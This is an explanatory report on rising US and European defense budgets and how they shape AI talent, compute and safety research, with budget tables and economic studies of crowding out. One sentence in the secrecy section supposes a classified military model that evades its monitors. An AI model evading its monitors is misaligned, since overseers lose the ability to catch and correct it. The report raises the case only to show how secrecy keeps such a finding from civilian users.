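# How rising defense budgets affect AI talent, computing power and safety research

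## What a defense build-up is and how it reaches AI research

A defense build-up is a rise in a country's military spending that lasts several years and is well above inflation. The United States appears to be in one. Its Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War) had about $862 billion in fiscal year 2025 and just over $1 trillion in 2026. The White House has asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for 2027, according to the department's *Overview* (2026). A US fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. Part of the new money is for AI.

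Sums of that size can affect people who never deal with the military. A university group working on AI alignment may find that the civilian agency that funded its last grant has less money, while a military agency has more, but for different problems. An AI company gains a very large customer with its own requirements, and perhaps a competitor for chips. A graduate student choosing between drone navigation and the study of why language models deceive their users will consider which one offers a stipend. The size of these effects, and whether they make AI safer, are much harder to establish than the shift in funding itself.

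In this report, talent means the people who can do original AI research or build the most advanced systems. Their number grows slowly because training a researcher takes years. Compute is the specialized chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI safety research is the wider field, which also covers testing models for dangerous abilities, making them robust and monitoring them in use. Open research has methods and results that anyone may read, check and build on. Safety research can be open or closed, since a company can test its models thoroughly and keep the results to itself.

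### From request to spending

News reports often give a single figure for "the defense budget", which may be the amount proposed, the amount paid out, or the amount at one of the stages in between.

The process begins with the president's budget request, which is due by the first Monday in February and is not binding. The armed services committees of the House and Senate then write the National Defense Authorization Act. The act sets policy and authorizes sums for programs but provides no money, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) explains, so its figures only indicate what Congress wants. Its policy provisions still matter to scientists, and the Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* lists 22 sections that directly affect research universities.

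Defense money comes from appropriations acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the usual process. Congress sets an overall limit, the appropriations committees divide it among twelve subcommittees, and the defense subcommittees hold hearings and draft a bill. Both chambers must pass the same text, which in the Senate may take 60 votes to end debate, and the president must sign it. If the bill isn't law by October 1, when the fiscal year starts, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps programs running at about the previous year's rate. The Pentagon started 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap or a government shutdown, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Under a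 stopgap the department cannot start new programs without a special exception, so a new AI project in a February request may have to wait a year or more for funding.

An appropriation only gives an agency the legal authority to sign contracts and award grants (obligations). The payments (outlays) follow later. The Pentagon has two years to obligate its research money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), so a budget increase may reach laboratories well after Congress approves it.

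All of this concerns discretionary money, which Congress approves every year. In July 2025 Congress also gave the Pentagon $156 billion, available until September 2029, through reconciliation, a procedure for special budget bills that need only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress had never before used reconciliation for defense appropriations, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026).

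The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) concluded in *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) that this one-time sum was partly replacing regular money. Adding it to the regular budget would therefore overstate growth. After inflation, the 2026 request for developing and buying weapons was 18 percent above the 2025 level with reconciliation money and 9 percent below it without. Almost a year after the act passed, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the reconciliation money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

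The 2027 request relies even more heavily on reconciliation, which would provide $350 billion of the $1.45 trillion total, or nearly a quarter. CSIS reported that by late August 2026 the House and Senate budget plans allowed for only $60 billion. Estimates of the request's effect on AI should therefore be based on less than the full $1.45 trillion.

### Why a larger total need not mean more science

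The Pentagon divides its research, development, test and evaluation budget into eight numbered categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists them, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) gives the amounts.

| Category | What the money mainly pays for | Fiscal 2024, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | New knowledge, with no specific application in view | 2.6 |
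| 6.2 Applied research | New knowledge directed at a practical aim | 7.6 |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Trying out new technology before it becomes part of a weapons program | 11.3 |
| 6.4 Advanced component development and prototypes | Building and testing prototypes | 39.7 |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | Engineering a particular weapon or system | 26.2 |
| 6.6 Management support | Test facilities and administration | 9.3 |
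| 6.7 Operational systems development | Improving systems already in service | 50.6 |
| 6.8 Software and digital technology pilots | Buying and developing software in new ways | 0.9 |

Basic research makes up less than 2 percent of the $148.1 billion total. The White House budget office does not count the last two categories, which make up over a third of the total, as research and development. Yet universities depend on the small early categories. According to the Congressional Research Service, nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money went to universities in fiscal 2022, and the department supplies 46 percent of federal funding for university research in computer and information sciences.

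Total military research spending can rise while funding for basic research falls, as in the 2027 request. Counting reconciliation money in both years, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows the total rising from $210.4 billion in 2026 to $343.7 billion in 2027, while basic research falls from $2.40 billion to $2.14 billion. Prototypes and improvements to existing systems together grow by $125 billion, nearly all of the increase. The request includes no money for the Army's line for basic research in AI and machine learning, which had $17 million in 2026, although the work may have moved to another line.

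Congress may refuse the cut. For 2026 the White House requested $2.07 billion for basic research, and Congress voted $2.35 billion. That was still less than the Pentagon had in 2025, even though the total defense budget grew in 2026.

The categories also sort work by how close it is to use, not by subject. Theoretical work on how neural networks form goals would count as basic research, while a test of whether a targeting system fails safely would fall into a much later category. The totals therefore don't show how much the Pentagon spends on AI safety.

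### Five channels

Military spending can affect AI researchers through pay and hiring, grants, purchases of compute, secrecy rules and contract terms.

Pay is the most direct route. More military demand for AI means more employers bidding for specialists whose numbers cannot grow quickly, so some of the money goes into higher salaries instead of more research. For instance, a drone maker with a share of the $54.6 billion that the White House wants for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group could easily outbid a university for a new PhD in machine learning. Economists call it crowding out when public spending displaces private or civilian research, and crowding in when it leads to more of that research. Higher pay can do both, since it also attracts students to the field.

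Grants influence which topics researchers choose, because researchers write proposals for the money available. Scientific American reported that the 2027 request would cut funding for basic AI research at the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, by 32 percent, while applied AI research at the defense and energy departments would grow. A professor could therefore end up working on a more military question without taking a job with the military or changing fields.

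The effect on compute is less clear. The 2027 request includes $46.0 billion of reconciliation money for AI infrastructure, compared with $2.2 billion for AI research and development. If chips are scarce, spending on that scale could delay universities' orders. If suppliers respond by building more factories and data centers, civilian users may have more compute in a few years than they otherwise would.

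Secrecy limits what other people can learn from the work. The law restricts classified research to people who hold a security clearance and need the material for their jobs. An engineer who discovered that a classified military model could evade its monitors might be unable to warn the people running a civilian version of the same model. The line for classified programs in the military research budget would grow from $37.2 billion in 2026 to $58.7 billion under the 2027 request. Some restrictions also apply to unclassified work. The 2026 authorization act extends limits on federal support for certain international research collaborations, according to Duke University's *NDAA Text Released, Vote Expected Wednesday*.

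Finally, contract terms shape products. If the public version of a model refuses questions about targets and a military customer needs them answered, the developer has a reason to train and test a second version with different limits. The same customer could also insist on stricter reliability tests than the company would have run on its own, and the contract would then fund a kind of safety work.

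These channels can have opposing effects. High military salaries may bring more students into AI while secrecy hides more of the field's results. Even a careful estimate of one effect is therefore not enough to determine the overall effect.

### Earlier build-ups

The United States went through five large build-ups between 1940 and 2010. The table gives approximate military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year.

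| Build-up | Peak | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1944 | about 37% |
| Korean War | 1953 | about 14% |
| Vietnam War | 1968 | about 9% |
| Reagan years | 1986 | about 6% |
| After the attacks of September 2001 | 2010 | just under 5% |
| Present | 2026, no peak yet | 2.8% |

Spending fell after the Korean War but stayed well above its level of the late 1940s. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, added urgency in 1957. From the 1950s through the Vietnam War, defense spending was typically 8 to 10 percent of GDP, according to EconoFact. The 2026 figure is a CBO projection reported in the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The United States Spends More on Defense than the Next 9 Countries*. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts its 2027 bill at 3.22 percent of GDP. On the same basis, the full $1.45 trillion would be a little over 4 percent.

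The present build-up is small as a share of GDP but large in dollars. Adjusted for inflation, the 2026 request of $961 billion is one of three high points CBO identifies in the past fifty years, along with the 1985 request ($717 billion) and the 2010 request ($1,007 billion). Its share of GDP is small because the economy has grown faster than military spending. Neither measure is quite right for AI, where the pressure depends on how military demand compares with the number of AI specialists and the supply of advanced chips. A budget that is modest relative to the whole economy could still be very large relative to either.

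It is also unclear how long the rise will last. CBO suggested that the 2026 request could be a one-year jump, the start of a few years of re-equipment like those of the 1980s, or a permanent increase. The duration matters for talent because a doctorate takes about five years, so a student who chooses a subject because of a one-year jump will graduate into a different job market.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

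Budget and contract records are the most reliable evidence of where money goes, but they reveal little about the research that was not done as a result. Statistical studies of earlier military spending can estimate how much it displaced or increased other research across many firms or countries, though most of their data come from industries and decades in which AI played little part. Histories of the Cold War and of the years after 2001 trace the money to particular laboratories and show how scientists adapted. They cannot show what would have happened without the build-up, and the best-known cases may not be typical.

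Secrecy is hard to study because outsiders cannot see the work that would show its effects most clearly. Surveys record what AI researchers think of military funding and what they expect to do about it, but people do not always act as they expect. Records of job moves show what researchers did, though rarely why. The company cases since 2025 match the question most closely, but there are only a handful, and much of the detail is in unpublished contracts. Forecasts put numbers on beliefs about the next few years and cannot be scored yet.

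## Budget and contract records since 2025

### Spending outside the United States

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Adjusted for inflation, spending was 2.9 percent higher than in 2024 and 41 percent higher than in 2016.

American spending fell by 7.5 percent, to $954 billion, while spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2 percent. The American decline has little to do with AI. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and in 2025 the Pentagon received no new emergency money for arming Ukraine or Israel. The Pentagon can also be slow to spend approved money. By the end of 2025, it had paid out only $65.1 billion of the $127 billion Congress gave it for Ukraine aid between 2022 and 2025.

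Europe's military spending, including that of Russia and Ukraine, rose by 14 percent in 2025 to $864 billion. Spending rose by 24 percent in Germany and 50 percent in Spain. China's grew by an estimated 7.4 percent to $336 billion. SIPRI does not report AI spending separately, so these totals show only that military spending is rising in most places where AI researchers work.

European budgets will probably keep growing. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense by 2035, including at least 3.5 percent on their armed forces and up to 1.5 percent on related needs such as infrastructure and cybersecurity. In 2025 only 23 of the 32 members met the older target of 2 percent, by SIPRI's count. Germany spent 2.3 percent and has promised 3.5 percent by 2029, an increase of about $60 billion a year if its economy stays the size it was in 2025.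 Germany has also exempted military spending above 1 percent of GDP from its constitutional limit on borrowing, so for now it can expand its army without taking the money from civilian science.

The European Union may also open its civilian research funding to dual-use projects, which have both civilian and military applications. Horizon Europe, its main research program for 2021 to 2027, must by law focus exclusively on civilian applications. In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper with options for loosening this rule. In April 2025 it proposed a limited exception that would let the European Innovation Council, a fund for start-ups within Horizon Europe, back companies with dual-use products. In July 2025 it proposed opening the successor program, which would run from 2028 to 2034 with a budget of €175 billion, to dual-use projects. The European Parliament and the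 member governments have to agree on the final rules.

A change of this kind could affect AI researchers even if defense ministries spent no more money. A group that studies how to detect an image classifier's errors could present its work as useful for both hospitals and drones, and might get funding more easily. A group whose work has no military use would face more competitors for the same grants. The size of the effect is unknown because the new program has not started.

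### The US budget for 2027, from request to stopgap

News reports usually put the White House's defense request for fiscal 2027 at $1.5 trillion, which includes nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy and $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's share is $1.1 trillion without the $350 billion that depends on reconciliation.

One reason for relying on reconciliation, according to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026), is that Republicans could pass such a bill on their own, so Democrats could not demand more civilian spending in return for their votes. The document also proposes cutting nondefense spending by $73 billion, or 10 percent. The choice of procedure matters to civilian scientists because bargaining over the regular spending bills helps protect their budgets.

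Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave reporters more practical reasons for using reconciliation money, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). He said it gives the department more freedom over when to spend, and that the department had also used it for one-time increases and for technology that changes quickly. AI is one such technology, and the department put most of its largest AI items under reconciliation. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", the second-largest of its eight headings after the defense industrial base.

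Congress showed little interest in the $350 billion. By August 2026, three of the four committees that handle the defense budget had written their bills, and all three kept to the regular $1.1 trillion. McDougal (2026) pointed out in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* that this would still be a very large increase. It would be about $242 billion more than the regular 2026 budget, and $91 billion more than the 2026 total including that year's reconciliation money.

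The fourth committee, Senate Appropriations, published its bill in November. The bill totals $1,072.7 billion, $25 million less than the request for the same accounts, but would spend the money differently. According to the committee's *Defense, 2027*, it moves nearly $69 billion of items from the reconciliation request into the regular budget. New multiyear contracts for munitions get $40.6 billion, the Golden Dome missile defense program $9.4 billion, the F-35 fighter $5.7 billion and drones from the autonomous warfare group $3 billion. The committee made room for these items partly by spreading the cost of several ships over more years.

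The Senate Appropriations Committee also objected to one-time money in principle. It argued that companies invest in research and factories when they expect orders to continue, and that a single large payment doesn't assure them of that. It added that a stopgap spending bill extends regular programs but not those funded through reconciliation. Both objections apply to AI staff. A contractor that wins a one-time award might hire machine learning engineers for two years, but it would have less reason to fund a research group or sponsor doctoral students.

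The midterm elections in November 2026 made the reconciliation bill even less likely. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said after the vote that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). He thought any smaller bill would have to cover the costs of military operations in Venezuela and Iran. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and that he expected a final total nearer $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). The presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee has talked of a cap at that level (McDougall, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, 2026).

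The Pentagon is operating under a stopgap funding bill that Congress approved on September 1 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*) and that expires on December 11. On December 7 negotiators still had no agreement. President Trump had just repeated the call for $1.5 trillion, but officials at the same event discussed a smaller addition for munitions, which Hurst put at $45 billion (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). House Republicans proposed another stopgap until March 31, halfway through the fiscal year (Brumidi Group, 2026, *Appropriations Update*). A Democratic Congress would then settle funding for the rest of the year.

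Two months into fiscal 2027, Congress has not passed a full-year defense budget, and the Pentagon is spending at roughly the 2026 rate. But even a final total of $1 trillion would leave regular military spending well above its 2026 level.

### The AI Arsenal

The largest computing item in the request is the AI Arsenal, a plan for government-owned data centers and supercomputers. The Pentagon currently pays for scattered clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon wants to replace these clusters with a single portfolio of hardened data centers at several sites, and to buy the first set of processors and supercomputers while the sites are still under construction. The buildings would meet the standard for sensitive compartmented information facilities,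 the secure rooms where officials handle the most closely guarded intelligence.

Published sources give three different prices. DefenseScoop and the Congressional Research Service give $29.5 billion. The news site MeriTalk reported $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure in the procurement tables.

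The $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion figures appear to overlap, so it would be a mistake to add them up. The $46 billion and the $53.6 billion of reconciliation money for the autonomous warfare group total $99.6 billion. If both belong under the $102.5 billion heading for technology and autonomy, as their subjects suggest, only $2.9 billion is left. Neither of the smaller figures would fit into that, so each must lie at least partly within the $46 billion. Most likely, the $46 billion covers all the AI infrastructure, the $29.5 billion covers the AI Arsenal proper, and the $4.2 billion is the portion that the department classes as procurement instead of research. It is unclear whether the $4.2 billion is also part of the $29.5 billion, so between $12.3 billion and $16.5 billion would go to other AI infrastructure.

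All of these sums depend on reconciliation. The Congressional Research Service lists no regular budget money for the AI Arsenal in the request and no amount for it in the bills of the first three committees to act. The Senate appropriators moved $69 billion into the regular budget, but the four items named above take up almost $59 billion of it. That leaves about $10 billion for everything else, too little to fund the AI Arsenal in full. The procurement line had no funding in 2025 or 2026, so it counts as a new program and generally cannot start under the stopgap.

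If Congress later funds the plan, safety researchers without a security clearance probably won't be able to use the machines. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government, which could include government teams that test models for dangerous abilities. Those teams might get far more compute than they have now, but outside researchers would not be able to repeat their experiments.

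### The autonomous warfare group

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over from Replicator, a Biden administration program to acquire thousands of cheap drones. The group works directly with manufacturers to test drones and the software that coordinates them. Congress gave it $225.9 million for 2026. For 2027 the White House requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of this request was in the regular budget.

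Much of the request would buy equipment, although it counts as research and development. According to Breaking Defense, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said research money can pay for items as long as the department does not buy a large lot of one thing. MeriTalk's breakdown of the $53.6 billion includes $39.2 billion for buying autonomous systems, building up domestic production and developing advanced technology. The group's money probably also accounts for most of the $60.3 billion in reconciliation funds that the Department of War requested for prototypes. A large part of the apparent boom in military research is therefore a plan to buy many drones, which creates jobs for production engineers and pilots as well as AI specialists.

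The committees approved far less. Both armed services committees and the House appropriators kept only the $1 billion from the regular request. The Senate armed services committee would withhold some of the group's funds until the Pentagon delivers several overdue reports, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate appropriators added $3 billion, spread across the military services. If that is in addition to the $1 billion, the group's work would receive $4 billion, or 7 percent of the request.

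Although the bills provide over 90 percent less than the request, $4 billion would be almost eighteen times the 2026 amount, and even the House figure would be more than four times as much. The comparison with 2026 is the relevant one for the effect on talent, because companies hire based on contracts they have or expect. A drone company deciding how many autonomy engineers to hire would therefore see a rapidly growing market.

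The 2027 request for all military research, development and testing also relies on reconciliation money. Without it, the request falls from $343.7 billion to $218.8 billion, only 4 percent above the 2026 total. The Senate bill provides $203 billion, slightly below the 2026 total but 40 percent above that year's regular funding.

### Research that was to shrink

The proposed cut would reduce the Pentagon's basic research funding by 11 percent, leaving it a fifth below its 2025 level. Applied research funding would fall 23 percent, from $7.94 billion to $6.09 billion. About $780 million of the applied research money for 2026 came from the 2025 reconciliation act, so part of the drop reflects the end of a one-time payment. Excluding that payment, the cut is 15 percent.

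Some published figures for these cuts are too high. In April 2026 Defense One reported that basic research would lose $3.7 billion, and CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* put the loss at $3 billion. Both amounts exceed the entire $2.4 billion basic research budget. The department's detailed tables, published later that month, are more reliable.

The tables for the Army show where money would move within one service. The amounts for 2026 include reconciliation money.

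| Army research line | 2026, $ millions | 2027 request, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| University Research Initiatives | 105.2 | 63.1 |
| University and Industry Research Centers | 72.4 | 53.6 |
| AI and machine learning (basic, applied and advanced, three lines) | 68.2 | none |
| Electronic warfare, advanced technology | 85.9 | 156.3 |
| Defense against small drones, advanced technology | 7.8 | 156.5 |

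Some of the AI work could continue under the weapons lines, since a counter-drone program, for instance, needs machine learning to recognize its targets. But moving the work from a general AI line to a weapons line changes which questions researchers can pursue. An Army laboratory could use a general line to fund a university group studying why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, but the same group would have to show that its results help shoot down drones to be funded under the counter-drone line.

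The proposed 32 percent cut to the National Science Foundation's basic AI research is part of a budget request that would shrink most civilian research agencies. CSIS argued that higher defense spending would not make up for these cuts, because military technology often begins in civilian laboratories. It cited the atomic clock, which grew out of physics research supported by the foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology and later made satellite navigation possible. CSIS also doubted that companies would replace the lost money, since they rarely have a reason to fund research without a foreseeable product.

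Congress rejected similar proposals for 2026. The White House wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress approved $8.75 billion. CSIS reported that some appropriators again oppose the cuts for 2027, while others are considering moderate ones. Based on the record so far, civilian research funding seems likely to stagnate or decline slowly, without the deepest proposed cuts.

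Even when Congress rejects a proposed cut, the proposal can do some damage that budget tables do not record. Universities decide in winter and spring how many doctoral students to admit, and in 2026 they had to decide while a severe cut was under discussion. A professor who is unsure of a grant may take one fewer student, and Congress cannot reverse that decision by restoring the money the following January.

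### Who receives federal AI contracts

Contract records show which agencies buy AI and from whom, but they miss purchases that officials did not label as AI. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (2024), from the Brookings Institution think tank, compares federal contracts that mentioned AI in August 2022 with those a year later. The potential value of the contracts, meaning the most that agencies could spend under them, rose from $355 million to $4.56 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 95 percent of the later figure. The money that agencies had committed rose much less, from $261 million to $675 million.

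In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers of advanced AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir, a data analysis company, that combined 75 existing contracts and allows purchases of up to $10 billion over ten years. These amounts are ceilings, and neither announcement committed the Pentagon to spending them in full.

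These awards went to established companies, not to universities or independent safety groups. The contract ceilings suggest that military work provides a larger share of revenue for firms that specialize in government work, such as Palantir, than for companies that sell AI models to the public. The conditions attached to a contract may matter more to a developer of advanced models than the payment.

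The records contain little information about staffing. A $200 million contract ceiling is not enough to determine how many researchers a company will assign to military work, or whether it will hire new staff or transfer engineers from other projects. A company could use a small team to adapt an existing model for a military network and spend most of the payment on computing.

### Comparing compute in dollars

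The request for military AI infrastructure is far larger than what the government provides for academics, but well below what technology companies spend. The table compares the main figures.

| Buyer or program | Amount | Period and status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, capital spending | about $400 billion | Spent in 2025 |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure, including the AI Arsenal | $46 billion | Requested for 2027, to spend over several years |
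| AI Arsenal alone | $29.5 billion | Requested for 2027 |
| National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion | Proposed in 2023 for six years |
| Pentagon's High Performance Computing Modernization Program | $0.24 billion | Funded for 2026 |

The companies' figure comes from their financial reports. Early in 2026 they announced plans to spend more than $600 billion in total that year. The National AI Research Resource is a plan to give American academics access to computing and data. A federal task force estimated its cost at $2.6 billion, but Congress has not funded it on that scale. Since January 2024 the National Science Foundation has run a much smaller pilot with computing that companies and other agencies contribute. The last row shows the program that lets the Pentagon's own scientists share supercomputers. Its budget would fall to $215 million in 2027.

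If Congress approved the whole $46 billion and the Pentagon spent it evenly over four years, roughly the period for which the 2025 reconciliation money is available, it would spend $11.5 billion a year. That is about 3 percent of what the four companies spent in 2025 and more than 25 times the yearly cost of the academic plan.

Based on these numbers, the military is unlikely to be the main reason universities have trouble getting chips. The companies' demand is far larger and exists whether or not Congress funds the AI Arsenal. A large military order could still cause delays if it arrived all at once, or if the government used its legal powers to put defense orders first.

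The comparison has several weaknesses. Capital spending covers land, offices and Amazon's warehouses as well as AI data centers, so it overstates the companies' AI compute. The military figure includes secure construction, which costs more than ordinary construction, so each dollar buys fewer chips. Spending also doesn't show who uses the capacity, because the four companies rent out much of it, including to universities and the Pentagon. Since 2022, the Pentagon has had cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a joint ceiling of $9 billion.

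The request also includes money that could increase the chip supply. The Department of War's overview lists $23.6 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries it considers essential. Microelectronics is one of several industries listed for that funding. Another $20 billion would back loans to companies that make critical technology. Civilian buyers could eventually benefit from new factories, but this money is also part of the reconciliation request.

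## Statistical studies of military and civilian research

Economists have used data on pay, company research budgets and productivity to estimate what researchers would have done without military money. None of the studies below examines AI separately, so their results have to be adapted to it.

### A model of the market for researchers

When the military hires more researchers, pay rises until enough people have entered the field or left civilian jobs to fill the new posts. The share from each group depends on two numbers. Supply elasticity, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. Civilian demand elasticity, *d*, is the percentage by which civilian employers cut their research staff when pay rises by 1 percent.

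Suppose that *N* researchers all work in civilian jobs and the military wants to hire *M* of them. If pay rises by a fraction *w*, about *s* × *w* × *N* people enter the field and civilian employers give up about *d* × *w* × *N*. Together these people fill the military posts:

*M* = (*s* + *d*) × *w* × *N*

Pay therefore rises by *M* / ((*s* + *d*) × *N*), and the share of military hires who come from civilian work is *d* / (*s* + *d*).

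To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 researchers and the military hires 900 people, with *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.6. Pay rises by 900 / (0.9 × 10,000), or 10 percent. About 300 people enter the field and 600 leave civilian work, so two-thirds of the military's new staff come from civilian research. The next table varies only the supply elasticity.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | New entrants | Leave civilian work |
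|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody can enter) | 15% | 0 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 300 | 600 |
| 2 (students have had time to train) | 3.5% | 692 | 208 |

Crowding out should therefore be worst in the first years of a build-up. It should ease as higher pay draws more students into research, if the build-up lasts long enough and universities have room for them.

The example also shows that measuring research in dollars can mislead. Civilian employers end up with 9,400 researchers, each paid 10 percent more, so their payroll rises by 3.4 percent while their research staff shrinks by 6 percent. An economist who looked only at civilian research spending would report crowding in. This can happen whenever *d* is below 1, and several of the studies below measure spending.

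Real crowding in is also possible. A military contract might pay for a laboratory or lead to a discovery that makes civilian projects more worthwhile, so civilian employers would want more researchers at any given rate of pay. For civilian staff to stay at 10,000 in the example, new entrants would have to replace all 900 military recruits, which at *s* = 0.3 takes a 30 percent rise in pay. Civilian employers would keep all 10,000 at the higher pay only if they had wanted 1,800 extra researchers at the old pay. When supply is this inelastic, even a very productive military program is likely to leave fewer people in civilian research for a while.

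### How pay, careers and topics respond to money

The best-known evidence that military research money raises pay is Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes to salaries. Using a large US household survey, Goolsbee found that the pay of scientists and engineers rose significantly with federal research spending, most of all in occupations close to defense.

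Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reports that federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of GDP between 1980 and 1984, during the Reagan build-up. By Goolsbee's estimates, this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. If federal spending on physicists also grew by 11 percent, it bought only about 4.5 percent more of their work.

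The pattern across occupations supports a link between pay and defense spending. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) reports Goolsbee's finding that pay also rose for electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers from 1968 to 1994. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, had no similar gain. A general boom in engineering would have raised pay in both groups.

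Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research public funding buys may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because part of the money goes into higher salaries. He also concluded that companies with no federal money do less research because they have to match the higher pay. For example, a computer manufacturer with no defense contracts has to pay its electrical engineers more.

Romer noted that the data were crude, and they mostly capture short-run effects. Romer's concern was whether the supply of researchers catches up later. Scientists and engineers in research grew from about 0.3 percent of the US labor force in 1950 to 0.8 percent in the late 1960s. Their share then stopped growing, although demand for skilled workers continued to rise. Romer partly blamed universities, which have a fixed faculty in each subject and little reason to expand science teaching when demand for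 scientists rises. In the 1990s, 21 percent of white students entered college planning a degree in the natural sciences or engineering, but only 13 percent of white graduates received one.

Foreign students responded far more strongly than US citizens. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates that US universities awarded each year in these subjects rose from about 12,500 to 19,000. Those going to US citizens rose from 8,000 to 10,000, while those going to other students doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. This difference matters for a defense build-up because security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so the military recruits from the group that grows more slowly. Foreign researchers can fill the civilian jobs that citizens leave, but only if immigration rules let them.

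Money can also redirect researchers who stay in their jobs. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money this takes, using calls for proposals on specific topics from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Scientists seldom applied for grants on topics far from their own, and were much more likely to apply when the call resembled their earlier work, according to a summary from the American Economic Association. In a 2018 version of the paper, Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a qualitatively small change of topic, took a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The elasticity of science*, 2018).

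Myers's findings suggest that a military funder would have to pay a lot to turn a specialist in language model deception into a specialist in drone navigation. Its money would mostly attract people who already work on something similar. Myers studied medicine, however, where changing topic can mean a new laboratory and new techniques. Machine learning researchers use many of the same methods on different problems, so they may switch for less money. Myers also found that the extra cost of directed research may be more than offset, because the scientists who pursue such grants tend to be more productive. The scientists most likely to move may therefore be those whose departure would most harm their old field.

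### Defense money and private research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that private research grows when military research grows, whereas Goolsbee's results suggest that it should shrink. The 2019 study used two datasets. The first covers 26 industries in 26 developed countries from 1987 to 2009 and separates research that companies fund themselves from research that governments pay them to do. The second is a French government survey of companies from 1980 to 2015. It includes about 12,500 firms that appear more than once and records how much research money each received from the armed forces ministry and from other agencies.

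Directly comparing public and private research spending would be misleading. If governments fund industries that are already thriving, private research would have grown anyway. If they support struggling industries, the decline could hide a real benefit. The study therefore uses changes in defense research budgets. Wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government move these budgets for reasons unrelated to the prospects of a particular industry, such as chemicals.

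They first predict each industry's defense research funding by multiplying a country's total defense research budget in a given year by the share that industry would be expected to receive, based on the previous year's pattern in the United States and France. When the total budget jumps, this prediction, which economists call an instrumental variable, rises a great deal for aerospace and hardly at all for textiles. Next they measure how closely actual public funding follows the prediction. Finally, they estimate how private research responds a year later to only the part of public funding that the prediction explains. Throughout, they control for permanent differences between industries in each country, worldwide changes in each industry, and each country's own trend.

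Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023) found that 10 percent more public research money brings 5 to 6 percent more private research. Their preferred estimate is 5.2 percent, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 to 9 percent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. For individual French firms the effect was smaller, at 1.2 percent, or 85 cents of private research for each extra euro of public money, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimates have also changed between versions. A summary on VoxEU gave a 4 percent response to the same increase, while the journal version gives 5 to 6 percent.

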